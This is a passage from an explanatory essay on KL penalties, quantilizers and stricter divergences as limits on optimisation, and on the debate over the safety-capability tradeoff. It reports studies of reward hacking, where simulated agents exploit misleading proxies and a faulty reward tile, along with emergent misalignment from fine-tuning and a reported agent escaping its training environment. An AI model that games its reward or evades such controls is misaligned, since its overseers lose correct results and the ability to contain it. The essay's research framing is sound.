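| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If errors in the reward are light-tailed, an error ten times as large is so much rarer that using it hardly changes the divergence. If they are heavy-tailed, the logarithm of the rarity grows much more slowly than the error, so the policy can gain the same 10 points of reward with almost no divergence. If the errors are also independent of true utility, outputs with huge errors are no better than average, so true utility doesn't improve.

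Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution, however high the target for the proxy and however small the allowed divergence. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Under similar assumptions, the same contrast between heavy and light tails appears when a system keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold, so quantilizers are exposed to the problem too.

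The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training under a KL cap is fairly likely to find them. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, a policy gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary outputs, and that it can give up ordinary quality to stay within the cap.

The researchers examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for adversarial texts and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the Llama model was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

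Gao and colleagues should not have seen a decline if light-tailed errors were enough to prevent one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models depend on true utility. In their example, true utility is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average. For the rest, it has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so extreme selection cannot raise average true utility more than one standard deviation above the mean.

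Heavy tails could also become more common as systems take on tasks outside conversation. Financial returns are known to have them, and a few headlines probably attract far more clicks than all the others. Designers can rule out the catastrophic case by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this would give a trading system no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

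### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on tasks where the proxy reward was deliberately misleading. The table describes what happened when an agent simply maximised it.

| Task | Proxy reward | Result of maximising it |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to the finish | Distance to the right | The car stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper: make a simulated leg travel forward | Forward lean at the ankle | The leg leaned forward and fell over |
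| Video Pinball: score points without trapping the ball | Game score | The agent trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The demonstrations were 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction q of them. The comparison also included a network that imitated all the recordings.

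The results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on true reward in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Full optimisation did better only on the proxy reward.

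This is almost the reverse of what the theory suggests. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for a guarantee, since trapping the ball could only lower the true score. Hopper had no guarantee, but people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so selecting for the proxy selected better recordings. Carey notes that a real quantilizer has only samples of human behaviour and copies the best of them imperfectly. Small values of q make this worse because they leave so little to learn from: the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

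### Penalties against harmful side effects of fine-tuning

Researchers have also tested KL penalties on language models already trained to be safe. These tests use the safe model as the reference policy, so they measure how well a penalty preserves good behaviour, whether or not that behaviour resembles a person's.

One threat is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday question. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four such datasets, with and without a KL penalty of strength 0.1. The second pair of columns shows how often the model gave the narrow kind of bad answer it was trained to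 give, which indicates how well it learned the task.

| Training data | Harmful in general, no penalty | Harmful in general, with penalty | Learned behaviour, no penalty | Learned behaviour, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 52% | 26% |
| Legal | 25% | 2.2% | 23% | 9% |
| Medical | 20% | 1.6% | 52% | 36% |
| Security | 26% | 2.0% | 17% | 7% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general harm, but also between a third and two-thirds of the intended learning. Because bad advice is an unusual thing to teach a model, the researchers also tested harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. It solved 30% to 38% of these problems when trained without the penalty, but at most 1% when trained with it, no better than before training.

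The penalty did much less harm on other tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language rare in training data, the model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with one. The penalty therefore seems to do most harm when the right answer contradicts what the reference model would confidently say. A system expected to overturn an accepted scientific belief might have the same problem, though swapped operators are an artificial test.

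Kaczér and colleagues got a better result by mixing 5% of ordinary, helpful examples into the training data. They chose examples to which a safe model assigned much higher probability than a misaligned one did. This cut general harm by 94% on average and left the intended learning intact. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that misalignment returned after very little further training without the penalty. Most of the scores in these experiments come from single runs.

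Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a range of penalty strengths in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They told a teacher model to be malicious, had it generate harmless-looking sequences of numbers, and trained a student, a copy of the original model, on them. Without a penalty, the student gave malicious answers to other questions 29.6% of the time. A penalty of strength 0.5 reduced this to 26.3% and lowered accuracy on the number task by 0.7 percentage points. At strength 5, the rate fell to 3.6%, but accuracy dropped by 12.3 points.

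The researchers got better results when they measured how instructions to be malicious change the probabilities the model gives to a set of test answers, and penalised only movement in that direction. Malicious answers fell to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy. On a different model, the same method lowered accuracy by about four points when the hidden trait was a fondness for some animal. This kind of penalty requires measuring the unwanted trait in advance, whereas a KL penalty also covers traits nobody has thought of but reduces capability more.

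### Does training on checked answers avoid the trade-off?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming leaves safety intact. They gave harmful requests to models before and after training. On average, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered the share of harmful responses by 3 percentage points, while imitation of worked solutions raised it by 25 points.

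Results for individual models differed from the averages. On the largest set of requests, the share of harmful responses fell from 63% to 38% for one mathematics model, but rose from 10% to 16% for the researchers' own 32-billion-parameter model. That was still well below the 50% reached by a model trained by imitation from the same starting point.

We can conclude little about the KL penalty from these results, because Cho and colleagues did not compare different strengths. Their own training runs used very weak penalties, with β = 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one. Their main theorem assumes that whether a line of reasoning succeeds is statistically independent of whether it is safe, so rewarding success leaves average safety unchanged at every β. Similarly, selecting the taller half of a workforce would not change average honesty if height and honesty were unrelated.

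The assumption is plausible for school mathematics, but less so for an agent that could succeed faster by breaking rules. For such cases, the researchers prove that the safety rate can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. But a policy that raises its success rate from 50% to 100% has a chi-squared divergence of at least 1, so the bound does not rule out a fall in the safety rate from 100% to zero.

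### Stricter measures of distance

KL divergence belongs to a family called the Rényi divergences. For an order α other than 1, the divergence is

ln( Σ π(a)^α · ρ(a)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer caps. The essay *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* proposes using this family of divergences to choose a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. The table shows what a divergence budget of 5 allows at four orders, for a rare action and for a task where quality is normally distributed.

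| Order | Highest probability of a 1-in-a-million action | Of a 1-in-a-trillion action | Highest quality gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 99.3% | 99.3% | No limit |
| 1 (KL) | 41% | 20% | 3.16 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 1.2% | 0.0012% | 2.88 |
| Infinite (quantilizer) | 0.015% | 0.000000015% | 2.80 |

Orders below 1 are useless as a safeguard because they let the policy take an arbitrarily rare action almost every time. Moving from KL to order 2 makes the one-in-a-million action 34 times less likely and lowers the quality gain by only 9%. For tasks where success comes in degrees, a stricter measure therefore makes the policy considerably safer with a small loss of performance.

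Chi-squared divergence also limits the damage from proxy errors in a way that KL does not. If the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is ε², its average error under the new policy is at most ε · √(1 + χ²). Suppose the proxy is exact except for one action in a million, which it overrates by 1,000 points, so ε is 1. A KL budget of 5 nats then allows an average error of about 410 points, while a chi-squared budget of 5 allows about 2.2. Similarly, in the heavy-tailed example, the policy that made an error of 1,000 points 1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Aminian and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues have proposed a chi-squared penalty for this reason, to stop best-of-n from getting worse as n grows.

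The stricter measures reduce performance much more when success is rare. The Rényi essay gives the example of an AI system that can solve a Sudoku, but not by a method it can copy from people. Its imitation of a human solver almost never fills in the grid correctly, so a quantilizer based on that imitation will rarely solve the puzzle unless q is tiny. With a KL penalty, the system may solve it, but not necessarily the way a person would.

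### When the feared failure never appears in testing

Cho and colleagues used 1,418 harmful requests, and Kaczér and colleagues measured general harm by asking 24 questions repeatedly. Tests of this size are large enough to detect failures that occur in several percent of answers. But a failure that never occurs in 1,418 independent trials could still have a true rate of 0.2% (at 95% confidence), or 2,000 failures in a million uses.

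Testing several penalty strengths does not solve this, because a slightly weaker KL penalty can make a rare action common. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster one time in a billion, and the disaster earns 1 more unit of reward than any other action. A developer runs 1,000 tests at each of β = 0.2, 0.1 and 0.08. By the exponential formula, there is a three-in-four chance that no disaster occurs in any of the 3,000 tests. The disaster rate is 1.7% at β = 0.06 and 33% at β = 0.05. A developer who saw no disasters at the first three settings and then relaxed the penalty to gain some performance could therefore start to see them often.

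The same formula suggests a more informative test, which is to weaken the penalty well below its intended strength in a sealed environment until something goes wrong. For the ideal policy in this example, the logarithm of the odds of disaster is a straight line when plotted against 1/β, so two measured rates are enough to draw it. Rates of 1.7% at β = 0.06 and 33% at 0.05 would imply about one disaster in seven million decisions at 0.2, which is too rare to establish with any practical number of direct tests.

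This extrapolation can fail because trained policies often differ from the ideal one. It also doesn't account for strategies that the system discovers later or that work only outside the test environment. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that the trends in their own curves may break down for models that can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their models were too weak to do.

A cap on each action's probability lets a developer use records of human decisions to bound the risk of disaster. If a million recorded decisions include no disaster, the human rate is at most about three in a million, at 95% confidence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then causes a disaster in at most three decisions out of 10,000, provided the imitator causes disasters no more often than the people it copies. With the same human record, a KL budget of 4.6 nats, the most that this quantilizer can diverge, allows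 a rate of up to 42%. The developer could not determine from the measured divergence whether the actual rate was close to 42% or close to zero.

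## Is the tradeoff between safety and superhuman capability inherent?

A KL limit can reduce capability and still permit disasters, but another safeguard might do better. People who call the tradeoff between safety and capability inherent could be making any of three claims:

- Tightening a constraint never raises the best reward that a system could earn.
- A constraint tight enough to make a system safe rules out useful superhuman work.
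- Every safe design gives up some capability, whatever method it uses.

Loosening a KL constraint cannot, by definition, lower the best achievable reward, because every policy within 2 nats of the reference is also within 5 nats of it. But training often fails to find the best policy, and a small penalty can help it find a better one, as happened in Diplomacy. The reward is also only a proxy for true utility. Gao and colleagues found that true utility peaks and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference, so beyond that peak, tightening the constraint lowers the proxy reward but raises true utility.

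Whether a safe constraint rules out useful work depends partly on how designers measure distance from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster in one decision out of a billion, and the designers want to guarantee that the trained system causes at most one in a million, even if the reward favours disasters. The KL budget must then be below 0.000006 nats per decision. If quality is normally distributed, that budget allows a gain of at most 0.0034 standard deviations. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 gives the same guarantee and gains 3.37 standard deviations.

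So a KL budget cannot by itself give this sort of guarantee and still allow useful work. Designers who rely on a KL budget need another reason to expect few disasters. The reward might not favour disasters, or the reference policy might give them zero probability, as a pessimistic imitator would.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. They measure, in bits, how much a proxy reward reveals about what the designers want. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy reward and KL penalty strength let an agent beat the best policy chosen without any information about what they want. The theorem does not establish how large the improvement is, and it could be tiny. The researchers add that limiting capability also limits the value a system can produce, and they call avoiding this loss an important open problem.

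### Doing human-like work faster

A system could outperform people without behaving differently from them, by working faster and in many copies. Suppose a thousand copies of an imitator each behave exactly like a good researcher but work 50 times as fast. Together they do 50,000 years of research in a year. If a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of making a particular discovery in a year's work, the copies should make it in about 20 years.

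The same arithmetic applies to harm. If a year of a researcher's work carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, the copies should cause one about every 20 years. They might do worse, because they share blind spots and nobody could read 50,000 years of research in time to object.

It is less clear that more work of the same kind produces better ideas. Critics of pure imitation point out that someone who studies a subject for months can then think things they could not think before, and that generations of people doing this produced science and technology. An imitator may capture how people work something out over a few seconds but not how they change over months. Developers could let the system keep learning, but the safety argument for imitation would then no longer cover it, because further learning could change its behaviour as well as its abilities.

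Others reply that a language model has learned from far more people than any one person could, and that nobody has shown that it can't use this pooled knowledge on a single problem. The experiments by Abreu and colleagues give this reply some support, since their model combined facts that no single expert knew, though not very reliably. Speed probably helps most on problems where people can recognise a good answer and mainly lack the time to try enough candidates.

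### Moving the reference policy step by step

Developers could also let a system improve a little, make the improved version the new reference policy, and repeat. Some already do this for practical reasons, as with ProRL's resets. The usual reason, given in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026), is that if the best policy is far from the starting model, a fixed reference keeps training from reaching it.

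*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that updating the reference model relaxes the original constraint, but considers this worthwhile if results improve. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) states that if the reference model changes every round, training as a whole optimises the unconstrained objective.

The safety problem is that trust in the original reference does not automatically carry over to its successors. Suppose each new reference keeps the half of the previous one's outputs with the higher proxy reward. After ten rounds, the system picks from the top 1/1,024 of what people would do, exactly as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 would. Hidden harm can then be up to 1,024 times the human level, so taking ten small steps is no safer than taking one large one.

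The strategy can work if people check each new reference before relying on it. As with human records, a million audited decisions without a disaster would put an upper limit of about three in a million on the reference's disaster rate. The next round can at most double that to six in a million, and another clean audit brings the limit back to three in a million. Ten rounds would take ten million audited decisions, which is a large but not unreasonable number for short tasks. However, the auditors have to recognise when a decision is leading to disaster, and this gets harder as the system's work moves beyond what they understand.

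A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested a similar scheme, in which a model imitates fairly good biologists and learns from its own outputs, so its idea of fairly good biology gradually improves. The author thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly, but not very comforting, because a continuous path could easily lead from an average person to a dangerous model.

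*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, advises against moving the reference when it is there to protect the original model's qualities. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while divergence grows and scores on separate tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. For such runs, it recommends strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier instead. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports the same tension for diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. Drift from the pretrained model makes exploitation of the reward more likely, but a strong penalty for drift can slow learning.

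### Restricting only harmful departures

KL divergence measures how unlikely an action is under the reference policy, not whether it is harmful. Suppose a system designs proteins, and the reference policy gives a useful new medicine and a new toxin each a probability of one in a trillion. Producing either with certainty requires a KL divergence of 27.6 nats, so a KL limit restricts both equally. It would be better to restrict only the toxins, but that requires someone who can tell them apart from the medicines.

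Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information needed to distinguish correct answers from accepted errors has to come from outside the usual training process. An automatic checker might accept two programs, one correct and one that works only on the checker's tests. The training record would be identical if their roles were reversed, so any method that uses only this record and makes the faulty program rarer would make the correct one rarer in the reversed case. No such method, including a KL penalty, can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. The penalty can still help if the reference policy happens to favour correct programs, but nothing in the record shows whether it does.

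The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers and use the results to correct training. In a test on a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell, this reversed the decline.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that predicts the effect of learning from a surprising reward before doing so. The agent forecasts two versions of itself, one that learns from the experience and one that ignores it. It scores both by its current standards and keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score. In one test the agent has to push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives extra points, which creates an incentive to push the box down. The agent rejects the experiences that would teach it to do this. In another version, collecting the points does not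 interfere with the task, and the agent accepts those experiences. A KL penalty would treat both kinds of change alike if they were equally unusual.

Across seven simulated tasks, the agent ended up performing about as well as one trained on the true reward. But it needed starting data free of cheating. For the four simplest tasks, the researchers got this data by removing the exploit from the environment, so they had to know what the exploit was. Their proof also limits the damage from each accepted experience to twice the error in the agent's scoring, but it doesn't limit the total, so small losses could add up.

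*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes penalising unusual situations instead of unusual actions. A robot that holds a tool strangely but leaves the room in an ordinary state would then receive only a small penalty. This removes some of the penalty on harmless novelty, but it still penalises good outcomes that are unusual, such as a cure for cancer. For chatbots the two penalties are equivalent.

People can also block harmful actions directly. Ebtekar and Cohen describe a 2018 system in which a human overseer does this until an AI overseer, trained on the human's decisions, takes over. The AI overseer can learn only from dangers that arise while the human is watching and that the human notices. Ebtekar and Cohen say that no agent can guarantee safety in a fully general environment without some outside guidance.

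### Starting from the best human work

The same KL budget allows much more capability if the reference policy imitates outstanding people instead of ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary researchers make a certain move one time in a million, and the best make it one time in a thousand. With a budget of 5 nats, a system can make the move 41% of the time if its reference policy imitates ordinary researchers, and 80% of the time if it imitates the best.

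Safety depends heavily on how designers choose the best work. If they rank everyone's outputs by the proxy reward and keep the top 1%, they have built a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and hidden harm can rise 100-fold. If they instead choose people with a record of both skill and care, they add information that the proxy reward lacks, and the result may be both better and safer.

A small group provides less evidence, though. If only 10,000 expert decisions are on record and none was a disaster, the experts' disaster rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. Records of top performance can also be contaminated, as Carlson found with chess engines among the highest-rated players. Imitators have also tended to play worse than the strong players they copy.

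Developers can instead ask a language model to write as an extremely capable and good person would. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that the model may then play a brilliant biologist whose invention makes pandemics easier to engineer, which is a danger with real biologists too. But if the developers keep selecting for better work, the model may imitate a biologist more capable than any who exist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist.

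Keeping a model close to its reference policy also preserves that policy's flaws. *Safety Instincts* (2025) started with models that sometimes gave harmful answers when attacked, and trained them to resist. With a KL penalty of 0.0001, a model resisted 99.7% of attacks but scored 5.6 points lower on a general reasoning test. With a penalty of 0.01, it resisted only 93.6%. The stronger penalty made the model less safe because it kept the model closer to the reference policy's less safe behaviour.

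### Byrnes's argument that some tradeoff is inevitable

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people should not reject a safety proposal merely because it has a dial with "safer but less capable" at one end and "more capable but less safe" at the other. He thinks every proposal will have such dials, and gives examples that do not depend on the design:

- Testing a system before release finds some problems but takes time, staff and computing power away from building the next one.
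- A system that carries out only plans that people understand is slower than one that acts alone.
- Access to money, computers and the open internet makes a system more useful and makes a failure harder to stop.
- A system that follows laws and customs cautiously will pass up some actions that would have turned out well.

One commentator on the argument noted that a list of examples is not a proof. An exception would be a design for which everyone agreed that further testing and supervision were pointless. They might agree because they were certain the design was safe, which seems very unlikely for a new kind of system. They might also agree because no test could find its dangers, but then cautious people would refuse to release the system at all, which would sacrifice even more capability.

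Byrnes is probably right that every safe design gives up something. But that would be true even if the only loss were an extra week of testing, so the size of the loss is what matters. Byrnes calls this loss the *alignment tax*. The tax is zero if a safe system gives up nothing and infinite if people can build only an unsafe one.

Byrnes proposes asking two questions about any design. Are there things an unsafe system could do that the safe one could not, even with extra time, money and computing power? If so, is the safe system also too weak to do superhuman research on AI safety? He would discard a design only if the answer to both is yes. A limited system could still be worth having if it helped people work out how to build a better one safely.

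### Applying the two questions to a KL limit

Extra time can compensate for a KL limit if the system gets a new budget for each attempt. Suppose a plan has a reference probability of one in 10²⁰⁰, so people would never hit on it. With 5 nats per attempt, the formula allows a system that knows the plan will work to carry it out in 1.1% of attempts. Over 100 attempts, it has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. But those attempts have a combined budget of 500 nats, more than the 460 nats needed to carry out the plan once with certainty. The repeated attempts would also make an equally rare disaster just as likely as the plan's success.

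With a fixed lifetime budget of 5 nats, the chance stays near 1.1% however long the system runs. In practice, the answer to Byrnes's first question is then yes, and designers who want a meaningful limit on total divergence have to accept the tradeoff.

Much safety research consists of tasks people already do imperfectly, such as writing experimental code, looking for errors in an argument or testing a model for bad behaviour. Doing these reliably could take a moderate divergence from the human reference policy. Inventing a method that would let people trust a system far more capable than themselves might take a much larger divergence, and no one knows how probable such an idea is under that policy. If the proxy reward measures how convincing the research looks, even a tightly limited system will tend to produce research that looks better than it is.

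### Would a modestly superhuman system be enough?

Supporters of limited systems, such as Cohen and colleagues, do not need to show that these systems can match unconstrained ones. A system that makes an expert's best decisions every time, never tires and runs in thousands of copies could be very valuable in medicine or engineering, even if it never had an idea that would baffle an expert. People could check much of its work, and it might help them prepare for more capable systems.

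Limiting AI capability now has support inside a leading developer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They propose limits that would loosen as safety methods improve, much like loosening a KL budget only after the evidence supports it.

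One objection is that the safe range may be narrow. If systems become dangerous only a little above human level, even a modestly superhuman system might be too capable, especially if it can build a stronger successor. Another objection is that people want superhuman systems largely to do things nobody knows how to do, which Marklund and colleagues describe as the great promise of such systems.

The answer also depends on how much safety research remains, which is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that even an extra year or two of alignment work, using what researchers can learn from current models, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align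 a superintelligent system within a year or two, even with AI helping on the research, and expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. A modest system might be enough to finish the work if Amodei is right, but on Lifland's view people would have to keep the limit in place for a long time while others had reasons to remove it.

### The pressure to loosen the limit

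Byrnes mainly worries that some people will set the dial for more capability at the expense of safety. Some are ambitious or over-optimistic, and others are desperate, perhaps because their company is failing or their child has cancer. Whoever loosens the limit gets most of the benefit, while a catastrophe would harm everyone.

A KL penalty is especially exposed to this because any loss of capability shows up immediately in test scores, while the rare disasters it might prevent do not. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty of 0.04 kept training on mathematics stable for longer but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. A team judged by accuracy would choose that method over the penalty. Developers who dropped the penalty in 2025 gave technical reasons, and in those experiments it served mainly to keep training stable, so they were not knowingly giving up protection against disasters.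 But their decision does show how quickly developers can drop a constraint that gets in the way of results.

The companies describe similar pressure on other safety measures. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said that this came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. It also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the current frontier, which would let people who want no limit avoid it.

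In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but believes competition can also improve safety. He says that when new hires tell rival employers they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, the rivals become more interested in that practice. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in the newsletter post *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that a company will accept a stricter limit if its rivals must accept it too. But caution doesn't always lower a company's share price, since Anthropic's rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

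### Cheap limits and enforceable limits

Byrnes concludes that a lower alignment tax is better because more people will accept it. Koen Holtman, replying to him, agrees that dials trading safety against capability are inevitable but disagrees that a low tax is the main goal. Holtman argues that in an arms race, no safeguard will work if selfish developers have to choose it freely. Society needs limits that it can impose by law or agreement, and developers will complain about any limit, however low the tax. He therefore thinks it matters more whether outsiders can detect a violation.

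Byrnes accepted that outsiders should be able to check a dial's setting and added this to his argument, but he maintained that the amount of capability lost still matters. More people comply with a tax of 0.1% than with one of 80%, even under the same enforcement, and someone determined to avoid a limit on AI could work in secret or move abroad. Holtman agreed that perfect enforcement practically doesn't exist, and the two now differ mostly in emphasis.

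*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, helps show when each of them is right. If a developer shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, it will adopt whatever adds the most safety for the least loss of usefulness, so methods that reduce this loss help directly. If it acts mainly to satisfy regulators, staff or the public, it will adopt whatever satisfies them, so a measure that outsiders can understand and verify may achieve more than one that sacrifices less usefulness or is technically better. Redwood Research expects both situations to occur.

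A KL limit does moderately well by Holtman's standard. An auditor with access to the trained model and the original reference can sample outputs and average the log-ratios of the probabilities the two models give them. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees, could make this possible. The rule would have to name one fixed reference policy and cover all later training, or a developer could comply by resetting the reference. The average could also hide the most important changes. If the reference takes an action one time in a million and the trained model takes it a thousand times as often, this adds only about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence.

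So far, OpenAI's own proposal is harder to enforce. Constantin notes that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting human-written text, much as cross-entropy does for the chess models. A minimum perplexity would therefore limit how accurately a model can imitate people's writing. A KL limit on later training instead restricts how far the model can depart from that imitation. Developers could comply with the perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to move a model's behaviour far from anything people do.
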